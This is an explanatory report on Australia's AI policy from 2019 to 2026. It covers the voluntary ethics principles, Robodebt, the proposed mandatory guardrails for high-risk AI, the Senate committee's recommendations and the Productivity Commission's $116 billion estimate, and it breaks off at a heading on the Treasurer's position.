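# Australia's AI policy, 2019 to 2026: from voluntary ethics principles to a National AI Plan, a Safety Institute and a planned regulator

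## 2019 to 2022: voluntary principles and the first calls for a regulator

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2019 its federal government has steered the technology mostly with advice and money, through voluntary ethics principles in 2019, a funding plan in 2021 and a voluntary safety standard in 2024. In September 2024 it proposed binding duties for high-risk AI, but it set them aside in the National AI Plan of December 2025. In November 2026 it again promised binding rules, this time for the companies that build the most capable models, with a regulator to enforce them. As of early December 2026 those rules had not become law.

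### How Australia makes rules

Australia is a federation. The constitution gives the federal Parliament power over a list of subjects, such as corporations and telecommunications, and leaves most other subjects, including police, public hospitals and schools, to the six states. If a federal law and a state law conflict, the federal law prevails, but often both apply. For example, a company that handles patient records may have to comply with both the federal Privacy Act and a state health privacy law. Salinger Privacy (2019), a privacy consultancy, reminded the federal government that most public universities come under state or territory privacy law.

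A law is binding because Parliament has passed it, and a court or regulator can punish anyone who breaks it. A department publishes a voluntary standard in the hope that firms will follow it. A firm can ignore the standard without breaching any obligation, unless a contract or grant agreement requires the firm to follow it.

Parliamentary committees can call witnesses, collect submissions and publish recommendations, but they can't make law or force a minister to act. Ministers can also take a long time to respond. A Senate committee on adopting AI delivered its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026.

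In that response, the government listed the general laws that already applied to AI: privacy, consumer protection and competition, anti-discrimination, corporations, intellectual property, online safety, workplace law, and administrative law (the rules on how officials make decisions). Since 2019, the debate has been over whether these laws, written with human decision-makers in mind, are enough.

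### The eight AI Ethics Principles

In the May 2018 budget the government set aside $29.9 million for AI (all sums are in Australian dollars), part of it for a national ethics framework. The federal industry department, called the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) since 2022, paid Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, to draft the framework.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), written by a team at Data61, drew on case studies to propose eight draft principles and a toolkit that included impact assessments, outside review and ways for people to seek redress. In one case, a supposedly de-identified set of health records went up on a government website in 2016, and researchers showed that they could identify people in it. In another, a Houston school district used proprietary software to rate its teachers and fired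 some of them. The teachers' union went to court because outsiders could not see how the software worked, and the district settled and stopped using it.

The department took comments until 31 May 2019 and received about 130 submissions, some of them scathing. Salinger Privacy and its co-signatories argued that the draft got the Privacy Act wrong and treated consent as the solution to every privacy problem. They saw secondary use as the harder issue for machine learning. If a hospital collects records to treat patients, training a model on them is a different purpose, which privacy law prohibits unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but getting it from everyone in a dataset of a million people is unworkable.

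The first draft principle required an AI system to produce benefits greater than its costs, which a system could do even if a minority bore all of the costs. Access Now (2019), an international digital rights group, criticised this principle and wanted human rights as the foundation instead. ACCAN, which represents communications consumers, asked for compliance and enforcement procedures.

The department published the final version on 7 November 2019. Stripped of its explanatory text, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) comes to this:

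1. Wellbeing: AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
2. Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
3. Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
4. Privacy and security: they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
5. Reliability and safety: they should reliably do what they are for.
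6. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them, and when they are dealing with an AI system.
7. Contestability: people should have a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects them.
8. Accountability: the people responsible for each stage of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and human oversight should be possible.

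The final principles met some of Access Now's requests. They dropped the net-benefit test, "do no harm" and a principle on obeying the law, and added human rights. They included none of the enforcement measures ACCAN wanted. The wording also became weaker. Seven of the eight draft principles contained "must", while the final eight use "should". The draft let anyone an algorithm "impacts" challenge it, but the final text limits this to those it "significantly impacts" and leaves the threshold to context.

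Anna Johnston of Salinger Privacy called the principles "motherhood statements" and said nobody had contacted her or her co-authors about their submission. Paul Shetler, who had run the government's Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus that the principles were a PR exercise and wouldn't change what companies did. Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank, Telstra, Microsoft, Insurance Australia Group and a smaller firm, Flamingo AI, signed up to pilot the principles.

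In practice, if a bank used a model to decide on car loans and the model turned down an applicant, the transparency principle would mean that the bank should tell her that AI played a significant part in the decision and give her the key factors, such as a short job history. Under the contestability principle, the bank should offer her a prompt way to dispute the result, with enough information about the data and inferences to do so effectively, and a human should exercise some judgement. Under the fairness principle, the bank should check whether the model refuses women or older people more often without good reason. If the model infers risk from her suburb, the bank should be able to show that the inference is sound. An identifiable person at the bank should be accountable for the model and its decisions.

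If the bank does none of this, no regulator enforces the principles, no fine applies and the applicant has nowhere to complain under them. She does have some protection under general law. If the bank refused her because of her sex or race, she can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission and then go to court. If it relied on a credit report, the Privacy Act requires it to tell her so. But no general law obliged the bank to tell her that a model had made the decision, and without knowing that, she would have had little reason to suspect the model of bias.

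The principles may have lasted longer than their critics expected. The Department of Finance maps practices for checking governments' own AI systems to the same eight headings, and in October 2025 DISR merged the principles and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard into its Guidance for AI Adoption.

### The Roadmap, the Action Plan and the National AI Centre

The same 2018 funding paid for a companion document on the economics of AI, also from Data61, which the government published in November 2019. *Artificial Intelligence* (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019), usually known as the AI Roadmap, proposed that Australia specialise in AI for health and ageing, for natural resources, and for cities and infrastructure. Two of its figures remained in use for years.

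The first is $315 billion, the potential value to the Australian economy of all digital technologies, including AI. It came from an earlier study by Data61 and the consultancy AlphaBeta, which also employed five of the Roadmap's twelve authors. The Roadmap gives the period for this gain as "by 2028" in one place and 2020 to 2030 in another. The global figure beside it, $22.17 trillion by 2030, comes from the accounting firm PwC.

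The second figure, 161,000 workers, came from Hajkowicz and colleagues' own analysis. They examined more than 4 million Australian job advertisements posted since 2014, classed 5,200 of them as closely related to AI, and combined the result with other data. They estimated that Australia had 6,600 AI specialists, up from 650 in 2014, and projected that it would need between 32,000 and 161,000 by 2030. The top of that range is five times the bottom, which they attributed to uncertainty about scientific advances and how fast industry would adopt them. The summary page gave only the top figure, as "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers". Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that number alongside experts' warnings that the country was well behind in building an AI industry. A forecast this wide supports little beyond the claim that demand would grow.

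In June 2021, the conservative Coalition government committed $124.1 million to AI in the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Australia’s AI Action Plan* (2021). According to SmartCompany's breakdown, $53.8 million was for a National AI Centre and four "capability centres" that would connect small firms with AI expertise, and $24.7 million was for scholarships, which the department expected to train at least 234 specialists. Almost $34 million more would let businesses pilot AI on problems of national importance, and the rest was for regional grants.

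The plan focused on adoption and created no new duties for anyone building or using AI. The government promised case studies from the companies piloting the AI Ethics Principles and continued a review of the Privacy Act. It also expected businesses that won grants under the pilot program to adopt the principles in their work, which was about as close as the principles came to having consequences in these years.

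The Coalition lost the May 2022 election, and the plan's capability centres, a $44 million commitment, never opened, according to Brandon How in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*. The Labor government that followed introduced a smaller version in 2024, with four "AI Adopt" centres sharing $16.3 million.

The National AI Centre opened inside Data61 in late 2021 to coordinate Australia's AI expertise and capabilities for business. The 2024 budget set aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and a new advisory body, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The centre moved from CSIRO to DISR on 1 July 2024. The advisory body was meant to provide independent advice from civil society, industry and academia, but the government had dropped it by December 2025, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory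 board plan* (2025).

The National AI Centre's remaining role is to provide practical help. It writes guidance, templates and worked examples, supports the AI Adopt centres and puts businesses in touch with local suppliers. It has no power to inspect or penalise anybody. Its executive director, Lee Hickin, was previously chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia and New Zealand.

### The Human Rights Commission asks for more

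A month before the Action Plan, the Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body, finished a three-year inquiry and reached a rather different view of what was missing. In *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) made 38 recommendations. They focused on "AI-informed decisions", meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They argued that agencies and companies often didn't know how to use AI lawfully, and that regulators struggled to keep up with the bodies they regulate.

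Farthing and colleagues' best-known proposal was an AI Safety Commissioner, which sen.news noted would leave enforcement to other regulators. The office would advise agencies and companies on complying with the law, train existing regulators, and monitor trends in AI to give Parliament independent advice. It or another expert body would also audit the government's use of AI in decisions. Farthing and colleagues insisted that the office be independent of government in both its structure and its day-to-day operations, but they were open to either a new body or part of an existing one. The AI Safety Institute that the government announced in November 2025 has some of the same advisory functions, but it is part of DISR.

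The report also proposed binding rules, to be set in legislation. A federal agency would have to carry out a human rights impact assessment, with public consultation, before using AI to make administrative decisions. It would have to tell people when AI had materially contributed to a decision about them, and they could ask an independent tribunal to review the merits. An agency that couldn't produce reasons or a technical explanation for a decision shouldn't use AI to make it. Companies would face lighter rules. They would be encouraged to assess human rights impacts and legally required to notify people of AI's role in decisions about them. Under that duty, the bank in the loan example would have had to tell the applicant about the model.

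The report also called for a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology in high-risk decisions, such as those made in policing, until Parliament had passed specific protections. The concern was that a face-matching error, which is only a nuisance when it locks someone out of a phone, can lead to someone being wrongly detained in a police investigation. Sadler's *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* reports that Human Rights Commissioner Ed Santow urged every level of government to hold off using the technology in such decisions until then.

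In the Action Plan, the government said in one sentence that it would "also consider" the report. When DISR consulted on responsible AI in 2023, the Australian Human Rights Commission was still calling for a commissioner and for limits on facial recognition.

### Robodebt

In 2021 the Commission named social security as one of the high-risk areas that needed stronger protections. Australians had already seen why. From 2015 to 2019 the federal Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments.

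Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records showed earnings over longer periods, often a full year. The department's system spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the person got a letter, and those who couldn't produce payslips, sometimes years old, could end up with a debt.

For a simplified example of how that goes wrong, suppose a benefit of $550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A woman receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights while out of work, then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all. She reports everything correctly. The system divides the $26,000 by 26, which gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. At that income, her benefit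 would have been $450 lower, or $100 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of $5,850 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

It was also unlawful. Entitlement depended on a person's actual fortnightly income, which an average doesn't prove. Lawyers inside government had warned of the problem in 2014. In November 2019, the same month the AI Ethics Principles appeared, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone was not a proper basis for a debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

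A Royal Commission, which can compel evidence but can only make recommendations, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Staff had made about 20,000 checks a year under the old manual system. At its peak, the automated system sent roughly that many letters a week. In two recommendations that dealt directly with automation, Holmes proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services (17.1) and a body with power to monitor and audit such systems (17.2). The framework would include a clear path to review, plain-language notice that automation is in use, and publication of the underlying rules and algorithms for experts to examine.

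Robodebt used only a division and a comparison, and nothing in it learned from data. It is therefore a poor guide to how AI models fail, but it shaped the AI debate because the failures around the arithmetic would carry over to a more sophisticated system: the method had no legal authority, nobody checked the result before the letter went out, and the burden of proof fell on people with the least means to meet it. If anything, a learned model would be harder to challenge, because people could show that Robodebt's averaging was wrong with old payslips and simple arithmetic, which would not be enough to show that a model with millions of parameters was wrong about them.

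The government accepted both recommendations. In April 2026, nearly three years after the Royal Commission reported, the Australian Government said the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the legal framework, following public submissions, a survey and roundtables. The framework is intended to be technology-neutral, so that it would cover both a scheme like Robodebt and an AI system.

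A narrower change has become law. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and what kinds of personal information they use to do it. The bank in the loan example will have to publish this information, but the applicant still won't have a right to ask how the model reached its decision about her. The Attorney-General's Department proposed such a right in 2022, and the government was still considering it in April 2026.

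## 2023 to 2024: the proposal for mandatory guardrails

### The 2023 consultation and the interim response

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the Labor government published a DISR discussion paper to ask the public where existing law fell short, and whether Australia needed more than voluntary principles to fix it. The department's concern was partly economic, because Australia was adopting AI slowly by international standards. One reason was that people didn't trust AI, and the department thought better safeguards might change that.

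The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions to its consultation on safe and responsible AI and published 447 of them, according to *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's 2024 report. The department reported in *Australian Government's interim response safe and responsible AI consultation* that over a fifth of the submissions came from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls.

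Most submitters wanted compulsory rules scaled to risk but disagreed about their form. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws or have regulators explain how those laws applied. Consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new legislation, perhaps an AI Act like the European Union's. Some submitters doubted that anyone could reliably sort AI by risk, because firms grading their own systems might underrate the danger and nobody could foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

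The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred, and that low-risk uses should continue largely unimpeded. It undertook to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI and to consult on them, but it did not choose a legal route. Lawyers nonetheless read the response as a decision to regulate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer titled its client note *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024), and Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* told clients that the government would seek to regulate.

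The government also asked the National AI Centre to write a voluntary standard. In February 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on binding rules. Its members included the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, according to *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), a notice from ADM+S, the research centre where all three worked.

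### What would count as high-risk

On 5 September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposal for binding duties. The department wrote in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. A survey released the same week supported this view. It found that 78% of organisations believed their AI systems were in line with the principles, but only 29% had adopted the practices needed to achieve this (reported in Allens, *Moving towards responsible AI*, 2024).

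The department wanted to prevent harm before a system reached the market, as Australia already does with medicines. It proposed two ways for AI to qualify as high-risk.

One was through its use. An organisation would consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
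- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. Face recognition, for example, could be high-risk when it helps decide who gets a government service, but not in every use. The EU and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing. A list is easier to follow, but it can catch harmless uses and miss new ones. DISR asked for views on which method to adopt.

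A system could also count as high-risk by being a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Assessing these models by their use doesn't work well, because the developer can't know what thousands of customers will do with them, and by the time a harm is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. DISR therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It defined these as models that can serve, or be adapted to serve, "a variety of purposes", which would include many small models as well as the most powerful ones.

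The department seems to have been unsure about going that far. It also asked whether the guardrails should cover all such models or only those above a threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. (Its glossary defined the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but thresholds of this kind count the total operations used in training.) In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia asked what the term meant.

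### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would have applied to developers, who design, train or adapt AI, and to deployers, who supply it or use it to provide a product or service. Ordinary users would have had no new duties.

The first three guardrails dealt with preparation. An organisation would publish an accountability process that set out who was responsible for what (guardrail 1). It would run a risk management process that covered effects on people and communities as well as technical faults (2). It would secure its data, check that the data was lawful and representative, and disclose where it came from (3).

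Two of the guardrails dealt with how the system behaved. Developers would test it against measurable criteria before release, and it would be monitored once in use (4). People would have to be able to understand the system, oversee it and intervene (5). DISR accepted that real-time human involvement is sometimes impractical and can make a system less reliable. In those cases, a person should be able to review the output afterwards and reverse the decision.

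Organisations would have to tell people when AI made or informed a decision about them and when they were dealing with an AI system, and make their best efforts to label AI-generated content (6). Anyone harmed would have access to a complaints process and enough information to make a worthwhile challenge (7).

The last three guardrails would let others check developers' and deployers' work. Under guardrail 8, developers would tell deployers about a system's limits and risks, and deployers would report serious failures back to developers. Under guardrail 9, both would keep records for regulators, and anyone training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government. Guardrail 10 would require a conformity assessment to certify that a high-risk system complied, before it went on sale and periodically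 afterwards. DISR left open whether developers could do this assessment themselves or would need an outside assessor, partly because Australia might not have enough qualified assessors. The choice was important because a developer that certifies its own work can repeat its own mistakes.

### A hiring tool under the guardrails

DISR considered an automated CV scanner high-risk because it can affect a person's access to work and discriminate against certain groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably not be considered high-risk.

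The software company would do most of the work before the sale. Suppose it trained the tool on ten years of hiring decisions, and most of the people hired were men. It would have to document the data and check it for bias. To test the tool, it might use 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the tool recommended interviews for 600 of the men and 450 of the women, it would be treating equal candidates differently. The company would then have to fix the problem, contain it, or reconsider selling the tool for this purpose. Amazon abandoned a real hiring program that favoured men. DISR did not say how small a gap would be acceptable, and left the measures to developers and technical standards.

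The supermarket's duties would begin once the tool had passed its conformity assessment. It would have to tell applicants that AI was scoring them, train recruiters to interpret and overrule the scores, and give rejected applicants a way to complain. If recruiters noticed that the tool marked down people who had taken time off to raise children, the supermarket would have to report this to the software company. If the supermarket retrained the tool on its own hiring records, someone would have to assess it again, and the supermarket might count as a developer.

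Under the proposed guardrails, a rejected applicant would know that AI was used in the decision and have somewhere to complain, and a regulator could ask for the test results. Whether a breach would carry a penalty depended on the kind of law the government chose.

### Three ways to make them law

The department set out three options. Option 1 was to amend existing laws sector by sector, much as Rishi Sunak's government in Britain had planned to rely on existing regulators. Businesses already knew these laws, and Parliament could learn as it went. However, agencies might define high-risk AI differently, and some might never act. Many existing laws also place duties on those who use AI but few on those who build it, so an amended workplace law might cover a supermarket that uses AI but not the company that made the software.

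Option 2 was a framework law that would set one definition of high-risk AI and one set of guardrails for everyone. Its provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing powers. Laws would use the same terms, but gaps between the regulators' responsibilities would remain.

Option 3 was an AI Act that would apply directly to developers and deployers, with an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers. It could exempt fields such as medical devices where existing sector law was adequate. DISR modelled this option on a Canadian bill, which lapsed when Canada's Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The drawbacks were possible duplication, the work of coordinating regulators, and the time and money needed to set up the enforcement body. DISR did not state a preference,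 but it wrote that good drafting could mitigate the first two drawbacks, which suggests it leaned towards this option.

### How the voluntary standard differed

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard also had ten guardrails, and the first nine closely matched the mandatory list. Its tenth guardrail was to engage with the people an organisation's systems affect and consider their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness, while the tenth on the mandatory list was a conformity assessment. The standard was guidance for every organisation and every level of risk, whereas the mandatory list was for high-risk AI only. The standard's first edition concentrated on deployers.

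The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) encouraged businesses to adopt the Voluntary AI Safety Standard to prepare for later regulation, and MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* gave clients similar advice. A supermarket that used an AI hiring tool and followed the standard would do much of what the proposed mandatory guardrails required, although nobody would certify the tool.

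### Objections from business

The consultation on the guardrails lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. Husic said the government would act "as soon as we can", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*.

Few business groups opposed all regulation. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supported regulation in principle, provided it could keep up with the technology and encouraged innovation. Business groups more often complained that new rules would duplicate existing ones. The Financial Services Council warned of red tape in industries that already had their own rules, and the Digital Industry Group, a technology lobby, wanted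 the government to clarify and strengthen existing laws first. The Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, similarly recommended adapting existing law before legislating for any gaps AI had opened.

DISR answered that the gaps were already visible. Someone who suspects discrimination may be unable to prove it without knowing how the AI system works, and regulators can't easily see how a developer trained its model. Thirteen academics agreed in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. An AI Act could avoid duplication by not applying where a sector law met the same standard.

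Other objections concerned cost and competitiveness. The Australian Institute of Company Directors cited the Productivity Commission's advice against rules stricter than those overseas. DISR replied that it had drawn on European and Canadian rules so that exporters would not face a separate regime, and it suggested simpler record-keeping for small firms. But matching EU rules does little for companies that sell only in Australia, and DISR did not estimate what compliance would cost.

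The Kingston AI Group doubted that Australia could regulate an industry based largely overseas. It proposed an audit body that would hold AI companies to their own statements about their products. Such a body could adapt faster than legislation, but it would have less to audit when a company said little.

### The Senate committee

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee published 245 submissions and held six public hearings, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. The Senate extended the committee's reporting deadline from September to 26 November so that it could consider the effects of generative AI on the US election. The committee concluded that AI had not noticeably changed the result.

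The committee's central recommendation was an AI Act for the whole economy, in line with Option 3. It rejected Option 1 because sector-by-sector reform would entrench the inconsistencies it was supposed to fix. The committee saw merit in a framework law but feared that some rights would still be left unprotected, and that Parliament would have to keep updating many separate laws as the technology changed. It wanted high-risk AI to be defined by principles, supported by a non-exhaustive list of examples, an approach that both the Law Council and the Tech Council favoured.

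The list would explicitly include general-purpose models. On this point, the committee drew on its own dealings with Amazon, Google and Meta. It asked Google which of 28 listed products had supplied user data for training, and Google answered that it used publicly available data. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages. The committee also cited Stanford University's transparency index, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100 in May 2024.

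These exchanges make a good case for disclosure duties but are weaker evidence that every general-purpose model needs all ten guardrails. For that broader requirement, the committee relied on the companies' market power and the breadth of the models' uses. It answered the objection that compliance would be burdensome by saying that firms rich enough to build such models could afford it.

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) contains 13 recommendations. Besides the three on the new law, three concern work. The committee wanted to treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, extend health and safety law to AI's workplace risks, and consult workers and employers on further rules. Three more concern copyright. Two cover automated decisions, including a right to meaningful information about how a system reached a decision and the reforms that followed Robodebt. The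 last two call for more support for Australian AI capability and a coordinated approach to AI infrastructure.

The committee's two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. Their *Dissenting report* accepted an AI Act only as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws couldn't fill. They argued mainly that productivity growth was already close to stagnant and that an AI Act would inevitably burden private firms. They opposed the recommendation on workplace AI because they thought it would impose red tape on harmless uses and might weaken the rules for dangerous ones. They also thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were robust enough. They may be right about coverage, but a small firm could also use a list to check whether its AI use is high-risk without getting legal advice.

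To show the stakes, McGrath and Reynolds cited a forecast that AI could add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. In DISR's paper, that figure is the top of a range that starts at $45 billion and comes from a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council. The senators also called the government's "complete inaction" a disgrace. That was an overstatement, because by then the government had published the guardrails proposal and the voluntary standard, and had amended the criminal law to cover AI-generated sexual images shared without consent. But it had not introduced a bill to make the guardrails binding.

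### Commitments abroad

In November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain, Australia joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which is not legally binding. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy told the Senate committee that signing committed Australia to developing safety policies and evaluation metrics, and to supporting international research on frontier AI safety.

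At the next summit, in May 2024, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, whose signatories supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programs or other relevant bodies, and to build networks among them. Australian campaigners later treated this as a promise to found an institute, but the declaration sets no deadline, and a research program would also fit its wording. Australia became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, a year before it announced an institute of its own. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Australian Government lists work with it among the Australian institute's tasks.

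In February 2025, Australia also signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. It had helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, a forum for governments and experts that combined its work with the OECD's in 2024.

Australia handled military AI separately, and DISR proposed to keep it outside the civilian guardrails. In international talks on autonomous weapons, Australia has argued that humanitarian law already governs them, and has not backed calls for a new treaty banning them. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Defence's science agency published in 2021, offers project teams three tools organised around responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability: a checklist, a risk matrix and a more detailed plan for riskier projects. Australia is also developing military AI with Britain and the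 United States under Pillar II of AUKUS, their security partnership. In a 2023 trial, the three countries exchanged AI models between drones and retrained the models in flight.

### Rules for the government's own use

Governments moved faster on their own use of AI. New South Wales has required its agencies to assess AI projects against an assurance framework since 2022, and to send some of the larger or riskier ones to an expert committee. An August 2024 policy from the federal Digital Transformation Agency required agencies to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. A federal department that bought the hiring tool would have had some compulsory duties, while the supermarket had only the voluntary standard. But the federal policy is an administrative instruction and gives a rejected applicant no new right to sue.

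From January to June 2024 the same agency ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, with more than 7,600 staff across some 60 agencies. In the evaluation, 69% of the participants surveyed said it helped them work faster and 61% said it improved the quality of their work, but only about a third used it daily. These results were self-reported, and the trial had no randomly chosen comparison group working without the tool. In July 2025 the government launched GovAI, a secure Australian-based platform where agencies can build their own AI tools, and that November it announced GovAI Chat, a chat assistant for public servants.

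## 2025 to mid-2026: reliance on existing law, the National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

### The guardrails lose their minister

In January 2025 Ed Husic said the government was in "the final stages" of its work on AI rules. The work stopped soon afterwards, and Riley reported in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government had paused the guardrails because the new US administration was taking the opposite approach. Labor won the May election, Husic lost his ministry in a factional deal, and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. Startup Daily (2025) reported that by August the government was moving to drop the idea of an AI Act.

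Husic and Ayres disagree about the reason. Husic told ABC News (2026), "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump." He said that Trump and Elon Musk had already attacked Australia's social media laws, and that the government decided to avoid another fight. Ayres replied that the change had nothing to do with Trump, and that the government had shown it was willing to regulate big tech by restricting under-16s' access to social media. Riley's report fits Husic's account, since the pause came before the election and before the economic advice that ministers later relied on. But Husic lost his job and his policy that year, so he is hardly a neutral witness. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the government abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation".

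### The Productivity Commission's case

The economic advice came from the Productivity Commission, an independent federal agency that Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked for five reports on raising productivity. In an interim report in August 2025, it urged the government to pause the guardrails and write AI-specific law only as "a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The commission kept that position in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

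The Commission thought that few of AI's harms were wholly new. An employer can discriminate with or without software, for example, so the law should target discrimination regardless of the tool used. The Commission wanted each agency to carry out a "gap analysis" of its own field, asking how people use AI there, how much extra harm that causes, and whether better guidance or enforcement of existing law could deal with it. If not, the government should amend that law or pass one that applies to any technology. It should legislate for AI specifically only if that failed too.

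Its model was the 2024 change to the criminal law on sexual deepfakes, because the offence applies to real images as well as fake ones.

The Commission supported the guardrails as voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. DISR had not worked out which risks existing law already covered. The proposal could label common tools such as ChatGPT high-risk regardless of how they were used. The guardrails also regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, rather than outcomes. Makers of medical devices already face similar requirements, so a second set would add costs without making the devices safer.

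The complaint about processes is less persuasive for the hiring tool. DISR had argued that a rejected applicant may need evidence to prove discrimination, and testing and record-keeping would produce it. ADM+S made a similar point to the Commission, which accepted that guardrails might solve some problems of proof and liability but wanted gap analyses to identify those problems first.

The Commission cited studies of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as evidence that regulation can do harm. One found that technology venture investment fell 24% relative to the United States, and another found that the entry of new apps halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term. A privacy law is also an imperfect guide to the cost of rules for high-risk AI.

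Some of the firms it heard from objected to uncertainty more than to regulation. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know the timetable, who would bear the legal risk and which uses would count as high-risk. Passing a clear law would have settled those questions too.

### Where the $116 billion comes from

The Commission estimated that AI would add about $116 billion to GDP over the next decade. It began with a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of his assumptions. Both calculations multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the gain in productivity there:

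| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70% is an average. The Commission assumed that AI would pay for itself in 50% of exposed tasks if firms built their own systems and in 90% if they bought ready-made products, with adoption split evenly between the two.

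The 16.4% is also an average of two cases, and the Commission again assumed an even split between them. Studies suggested that AI cuts the labour needed for a task by about 21.5%. If a firm saves only labour, which accounts for 53% of income in the economy, productivity rises by 11.4%. If it also saves on equipment and office space, because eight programmers with eight laptops can do the work of ten, productivity rises by the full 21.5%.

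These gains are in multifactor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. Dividing 2.3% by labour's 53% share gives a 4.3% rise in output per worker. On annual GDP of $2.67 trillion, that is roughly $116 billion, or $4,400 a person. The $116 billion is therefore the increase in one year's output once the gains have arrived, not a total over ten years.

The result depends heavily on the adoption assumption. If AI paid for itself in only half of the exposed tasks, the productivity gain would be about 1.6%. The gain could also be much higher than 2.3%, since most of the evidence on individual tasks came from older models, and the Commission called its estimate conservative. Estimates in other studies ranged from 0.5% to 13%. The Commission compared an economy with AI to one without it and did not model an economy with guardrails, so the $116 billion figure does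 not measure what the guardrails would have cost.

### The Treasurer's middle path and the case for an Act

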